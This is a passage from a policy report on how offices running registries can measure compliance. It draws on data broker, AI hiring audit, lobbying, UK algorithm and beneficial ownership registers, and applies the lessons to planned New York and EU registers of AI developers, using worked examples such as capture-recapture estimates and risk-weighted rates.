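The two groups are careful not to conclude that 61 percent of brokers comply in California. Some of the 291 have lawful reasons not to be on California's registry. Vermont's law covers credit-reporting companies that California's excludes. A broker may trade only in the data of Texans, fall below California's size thresholds, or have left the business since it registered in 2020. Counting these brokers as noncompliant understates compliance. The comparison also misses brokers that have never registered anywhere, which overstates it.

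If 100 of the 291 don't have to register in California, the rate would be 459 out of 650, or 71 percent. If all 291 should register and another 150 brokers have never registered anywhere, the rate would be 459 out of 900, or 51 percent. Both scenarios are plausible, and the data aren't enough to rule out either one.

Matching also produces mistakes. The letter to Vermont named a company, InfoPay, that had registered there that January. One error among 309 names is a good record, but it is another reason for regulators to contact companies before naming them.

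The number of registered brokers in California has grown since. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* later reported 522 brokers on the register. By February 2026 more than 575 had signed up to the state's new system for deleting personal data, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Sees Surge in Data Broker Sign-Ups* (2026). The rise followed the creation of an enforcement team in November 2025, which may have caused it. But the deletion system opened in January, when brokers have to register anyway, so nobody can say how much the team contributed.

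For frontier developers, New York could compare its list with the EU's list of models with systemic risk. The EU's rule also covers smaller models and companies with less revenue, so a lab that appears only on the EU's list might not have to file in New York. The office should ask such a lab why it hasn't filed before assuming a breach. For ordinary providers, records of public contracts are probably the most reliable comparison, but app stores and product catalogues cover more companies. All of these sources are more likely to include companies that want customers to find them.

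### Estimating how many are on neither list

Matching finds companies that are on another list but not on the register. Capture-recapture estimates how many are on neither. Ecologists invented it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose 120 developers are on the register, an independent list names 200 developers that should be, and 60 developers are on both. Of the 200 on the independent list, 60 have registered, which is 30 percent. If the independent list is a fair sample of everyone who should register, then 30 percent of everyone has registered, and the 120 on the register are 30 percent of the total:

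120 × 200 / 60 = 400

The two lists together name 260 developers, so the method implies that another 140 are on neither list. Chance alone makes the total of 400 uncertain by about 60 either way, which puts the compliance rate between 26 and 35 percent.

The larger danger is that the independent list isn't a fair sample. Well-known companies are more likely to register, because they have lawyers, and more likely to appear on any list an outsider compiles. The table shows how counts of 120, 200 and 60 could arise when the true total is 700.

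| Developers | Should register | On the register | On the independent list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 100 | 60 | 80 | 48 |
| Others | 600 | 60 | 120 | 12 |
| All | 700 | 120 | 200 | 60 |

Sixty percent of the well-known developers have registered but only 10 percent of the others, so the true registration rate is 120 out of 700, or 17 percent. The simple calculation gives 30 percent because well-known developers make up 40 percent of the independent list but only 14 percent of all developers that should register.

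Doing the calculation separately for each group corrects the error:

60 × 80 / 48 = 100

60 × 120 / 12 = 600

This works only if the office can sort developers into groups whose members are about equally easy to find. Company size and years in business would be sensible criteria to start with. Some differences will remain within each group, so the office should generally treat the result as an upper limit on compliance.

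Two other errors make compliance look lower than it is. If the office misses ten of the 60 matches because companies registered under their legal names but sell under brand names, the estimated total rises to 480 and estimated compliance falls to 25 percent. If the independent list includes 50 unregistered companies that didn't have to register, removing them cuts the list to 150 names, lowers the estimated total to 300 and raises estimated compliance to 40 percent. The office therefore has to check the names on the independent list before calculating compliance.

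The office also has to calculate the estimate before it writes to anyone. If letters to the 140 listed companies that hadn't registered led 70 of them to register, the register would have 190 entries, 130 of them also on the list. The estimated total would then be only 292, and estimated compliance would be 65 percent. If the actual total was 400, compliance would have risen only to 48 percent. Once the office has used a list for enforcement, it can no longer use that list to measure compliance and needs a new one for the next estimate.

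With ten or so frontier developers none of this is worth doing. Somebody should simply look up each company.

### Inspecting what companies publish

Some rules require companies to publish information, so anyone can check whether they did. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank job applicants in a way that largely decides who advances. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use the software.

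For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators with an hour of training searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked their findings. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

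The paper's title refers to what these figures can't show, which is whether an employer with no visible audit is breaking the law. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software doesn't count because a person makes the final choice, a decision the law leaves to the employer. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the researchers didn't look. They therefore report how many employers visibly complied and don't call the others non-compliant.

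Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said that the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in the city. These answers come from the few employers willing to reply, and nobody could verify them. In a companion study, auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then decided not to publish the audit.

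The sample was skewed toward large firms with professional jobs, because most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates or offered well-known internships. Such firms seem more likely than small ones to know about the law, which would make visible compliance look better than it was across the city. They may also be more likely to use the software, which could have the opposite effect.

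An official inspector can demand answers, which the students couldn't, but can still miss violations by checking carelessly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some companies may have had more than one, so this doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 were in breach. But from the department's figures alone, it would have seemed that almost every company that had published an audit had done it properly.

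The comptroller also tested the complaint system that the department relied on to find offenders. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline were misrouted and never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. An AI registry should test its own complaint line in the same way before it treats few complaints as a sign of compliance.

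Officials could also use test calls to help measure registration of AI agents, where no list of operators exists. If a law required banks and shops to ask agents for a registration code, officials could send 200 test agents without one and count the refusals. If 150 were refused, businesses would be enforcing the rule three times in four. Officials would still need a household survey to learn what share of operators have a code.

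The AI Act reduces this problem for providers that exempt themselves from the high-risk rules, because they must register the exemption. But a provider that believes its product falls outside Annex III altogether files nothing, and its silence is as hard to interpret as a New York employer's.

### Sampling filings for accuracy

A complete register can still contain errors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has checked the accuracy of lobbyists' filings every year for 19 years. Lobbyists must register, report every three months whom they lobbied and for how much money, and report their political contributions twice a year.

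GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined a random sample of 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports. Auditors interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents to support each part of the report. Lobbyists could document their income or expenses in an estimated 94 percent of reports, the issues they had listed in 87 percent, and the names of everyone who had lobbied in 80 percent. Because the sample was small, most of these estimates could be off by up to ten percentage points.

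The sample leaves out reports that showed no activity or less than $5,000, because they contained nothing to verify, so it would miss a lobbyist who falsely reported no activity. Missing documents don't prove that a report is false, since the law doesn't require lobbyists to keep any.

Checking a filer's own papers is also a poor way to find omissions. The GAO searched firms' websites and a commercial database for lobbyists' past jobs, and estimated that 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose a former government job that the law covers. It also compared a separate sample of 160 contribution reports with the Federal Election Commission's records and estimated that 7 percent omitted at least one contribution. New York's office could look for omitted shareholders by comparing a statement with announcements of investment rounds.

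All of this evidence covers only people who file. The GAO points out that the law doesn't require it to look for lobbyists who never registered. Over ten years, officials in Congress referred 12,391 cases of missing reports to federal prosecutors, but these cases involved people who had registered and later stopped filing, some only because they had changed jobs.

The GAO also found a mistake in its own scoring. From 2016 to 2024 it had scored lobbyists on every issue, agency and name listed in a report, including items that the lobbyists said weren't relevant to that quarter. This understated compliance on those items by up to 11 points. The GAO could correct nine years of results because it still had the underlying data. A new registry should also keep its underlying data, and write down how it will score entries before it starts scoring.

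For the EU database, a random sample of 100 entries a year would give similar precision, and checking them would take one inspector about ten weeks at half a day each. A random sample will contain few of the riskiest systems, so the office could check extra ones and give them less weight when calculating the average. New York can check every statement.

### Two registers with a target

Some registers start with an estimate of how many entries to expect. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public record of the algorithms that government bodies use. It was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. By May 2025 the record held 59 entries, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so at most six dated from the voluntary period, according to figures in the government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard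 (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, which sets out which bodies and tools the duty to register covers, came out in December 2024, ten months after the duty. Until then, nobody could have calculated a compliance rate. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, explains in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom Digital Governance Story* that ministers' agreement didn't make teams send in their records, so her office drew up a plan to work with the teams.

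The government then set a target it could check. It promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every tool that fell under the duty and that departments had identified by March of that year. It met the promise, and the record later reached 125 entries, according to the OECD page *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. So compliance was 100 percent, measured against a list that the departments had drawn up themselves. The target left out the public bodies attached to departments, some of which also have to register, and any tool that a department hadn't noticed or hadn't thought of as an algorithm.

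No outside body reviews the British records. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) explains that a senior official in each organisation answers for their accuracy. Britain therefore has a target for the number of entries but no published measure of their accuracy, while the reverse is true of American lobbying disclosure.

The US register of beneficial owners was meant to be far larger. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who really owned or controlled them, much as New York asks frontier developers for their shareholders. FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file in 2024, the first year. It could estimate this because a company has to register with a state to exist, so state records showed roughly how many there were. Even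 so, FinCEN had to guess how many would fall under the law's 23 exemptions. No similar record shows how many AI developers there are.

Companies that already existed had until 1 January 2025 to file. By the start of December FinCEN had received about 9.5 million reports, or 29 percent of the expected number. That share wasn't a compliance rate, because most of the missing reports weren't yet due and many people file at the last moment. The count could also include updates, which companies had to send when their details changed. Still, FinCEN had tried to publicise the duty all year, and the fine was more than $500 a day, so 23 million missing reports with a month to go suggested that many owners had never heard of the duty.

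We will never know what the compliance rate would have been after the deadline, because a federal judge in Texas suspended the Corporate Transparency Act nationwide on 3 December 2024. The duty to file went in and out of force for weeks as other courts ruled. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that had registered to do business there. The number of companies required to file fell from 32.6 million to a tiny fraction of that, and millions of small companies had already filed reports that were no longer required. A registry whose scope changes should calculate separate compliance rates for the old scope and the new one. Otherwise, the fall in the number required to file will look like a rise in compliance.

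### Four different rates

The studies of lobbying, data brokers and the British record measured different things, and a registry needs to distinguish between them. Suppose 1,000 providers should register and 200 of them have especially risky systems. If 700 have registered by the end of the year, but only 80 of these have especially risky systems, the registration rate is 70% overall but 40% among the providers with the riskiest systems.

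| What the office measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count: registered by the end of the year | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Timeliness: registered by the deadline | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Accuracy: registered, with no important errors | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |
| Weighted by risk: a risky system counts five times | (80 × 5 + 620) / (200 × 5 + 800) | 57% |

An office that reported only the first figure would be telling the truth and leaving out most of what matters.

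California's data brokers show that a count of registrations can greatly overstate compliance. For *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) read the privacy policies of all 522 registered brokers in the summer of 2025. The law requires brokers to publish how many consumer requests they received under each of several privacy rights, such as the right to have personal data deleted. Only 9 percent published everything required, and 54 percent published a figure for total requests, but a count of registrations would treat all 522 as compliant.

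The register was little help in checking because the state had stored blank answers as zeros. The researchers couldn't tell a broker that had received no requests from one that hadn't answered. An AI register could easily have the same flaw, for instance if it recorded "no" for every provider that skipped a question about serious incidents.

California's regulator treats a wrong entry much like a missing one. CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) warns that brokers owe a fine for each day that incorrect information stays on the register. The advisory itself, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2026-01* (2026), bases this on a clause that fines brokers for each day they fail to register "as required". New York's section 1428 explicitly sets a fine for false information that isn't corrected, so New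 York's office doesn't need to rely on a similar interpretation.

The office should measure timeliness separately because a late entry may have been missing when somebody needed it. The British record, the lobbying reports and the clinical trial results all improved long after their deadlines, and a rate taken at the end of the year doesn't show that delay. The office should also note which developers filed only after a letter. If 100 of the 700 developers that filed did so only after a letter, the voluntary rate is 60 percent.

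For frontier developers, the obvious weight is computing power. Suppose ten labs should register, nine have, and the missing one does 30 percent of all the training. The share of labs registered is 90 percent, but the compute-weighted rate is 70 percent. The tax gap similarly counts each non-filer by the tax they owe. New York's statement contains nothing about models, so the office would have to rely on rough public estimates of how much computing each lab uses. One lab's figure can also change the result substantially. It would be more honest to publish both rates and name the missing lab.

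Risk weights are even more open to argument. The example counts a risky system five times, but a weight of ten would lower the rate to 51 percent. The office should set the weights before it sees the results.

### What to record before a duty starts

The number of registrations starts at zero when a registration duty begins and will rise whatever the office does, so the office can't tell from the rise whether a letter, a fine or the duty itself achieved anything. To estimate their effects later, it needs information that it can collect only before the duty begins, or at least much more cheaply then.

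New York has less than four weeks left, but its office could still make a dated list of the companies it expects to file, with its reasons. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide in February that the companies that didn't file probably weren't covered. The EU may have another year before its database duty takes effect, which is long enough to draw a random sample of companies and find out how many of them should register.

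The most useful things to keep are:

- a dated list of companies that the duty probably covers, with the source of each name, which the office doesn't use for enforcement until it has measured compliance once;
- copies of product pages and sales material, because a tool that "ranks applicants" in 2026 may only "organise" them after registration begins;
- public estimates of training runs and revenue for labs on both sides of the thresholds, so that economists can later see whether companies bunched just below them;
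- the date and wording of every letter the office sends, and to whom;
- regular copies of the register itself, since an entry that a company later corrects should show what it said before.

The office should also plan in advance to vary at random how it treats companies. If it has 1,000 names, it could write to a random half in the first week and to the other half eight weeks later. If 24 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second have registered by the seventh week, the letter added ten percentage points. Sending all the letters at once would be only slightly faster, and the office couldn't separate the effect of the letter from that of the news coverage.

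Measuring the effect of the duty itself is harder, because every covered company gets it at the same time. The office needs an outcome that existed before the register did. It could take 200 high-risk products at random and see for how many an inspector can find the responsible company, a working contact and the stated purpose within an hour. It should do the same for 200 similar products just outside the rule. Suppose the inspector succeeds with 60 percent of the covered products before the duty and 85 percent a year after it starts, while the figure for the others rises from 55 to 62 percent. The others show what would probably have happened anyway, so the duty's effect is

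(85 − 60) − (62 − 55) = 18 percentage points

The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. The office can check this only if it has measured both groups at least twice before the start. The comparison also fails if companies near the boundary redescribe their products to leave the covered group, so the office should count each product in its original group.
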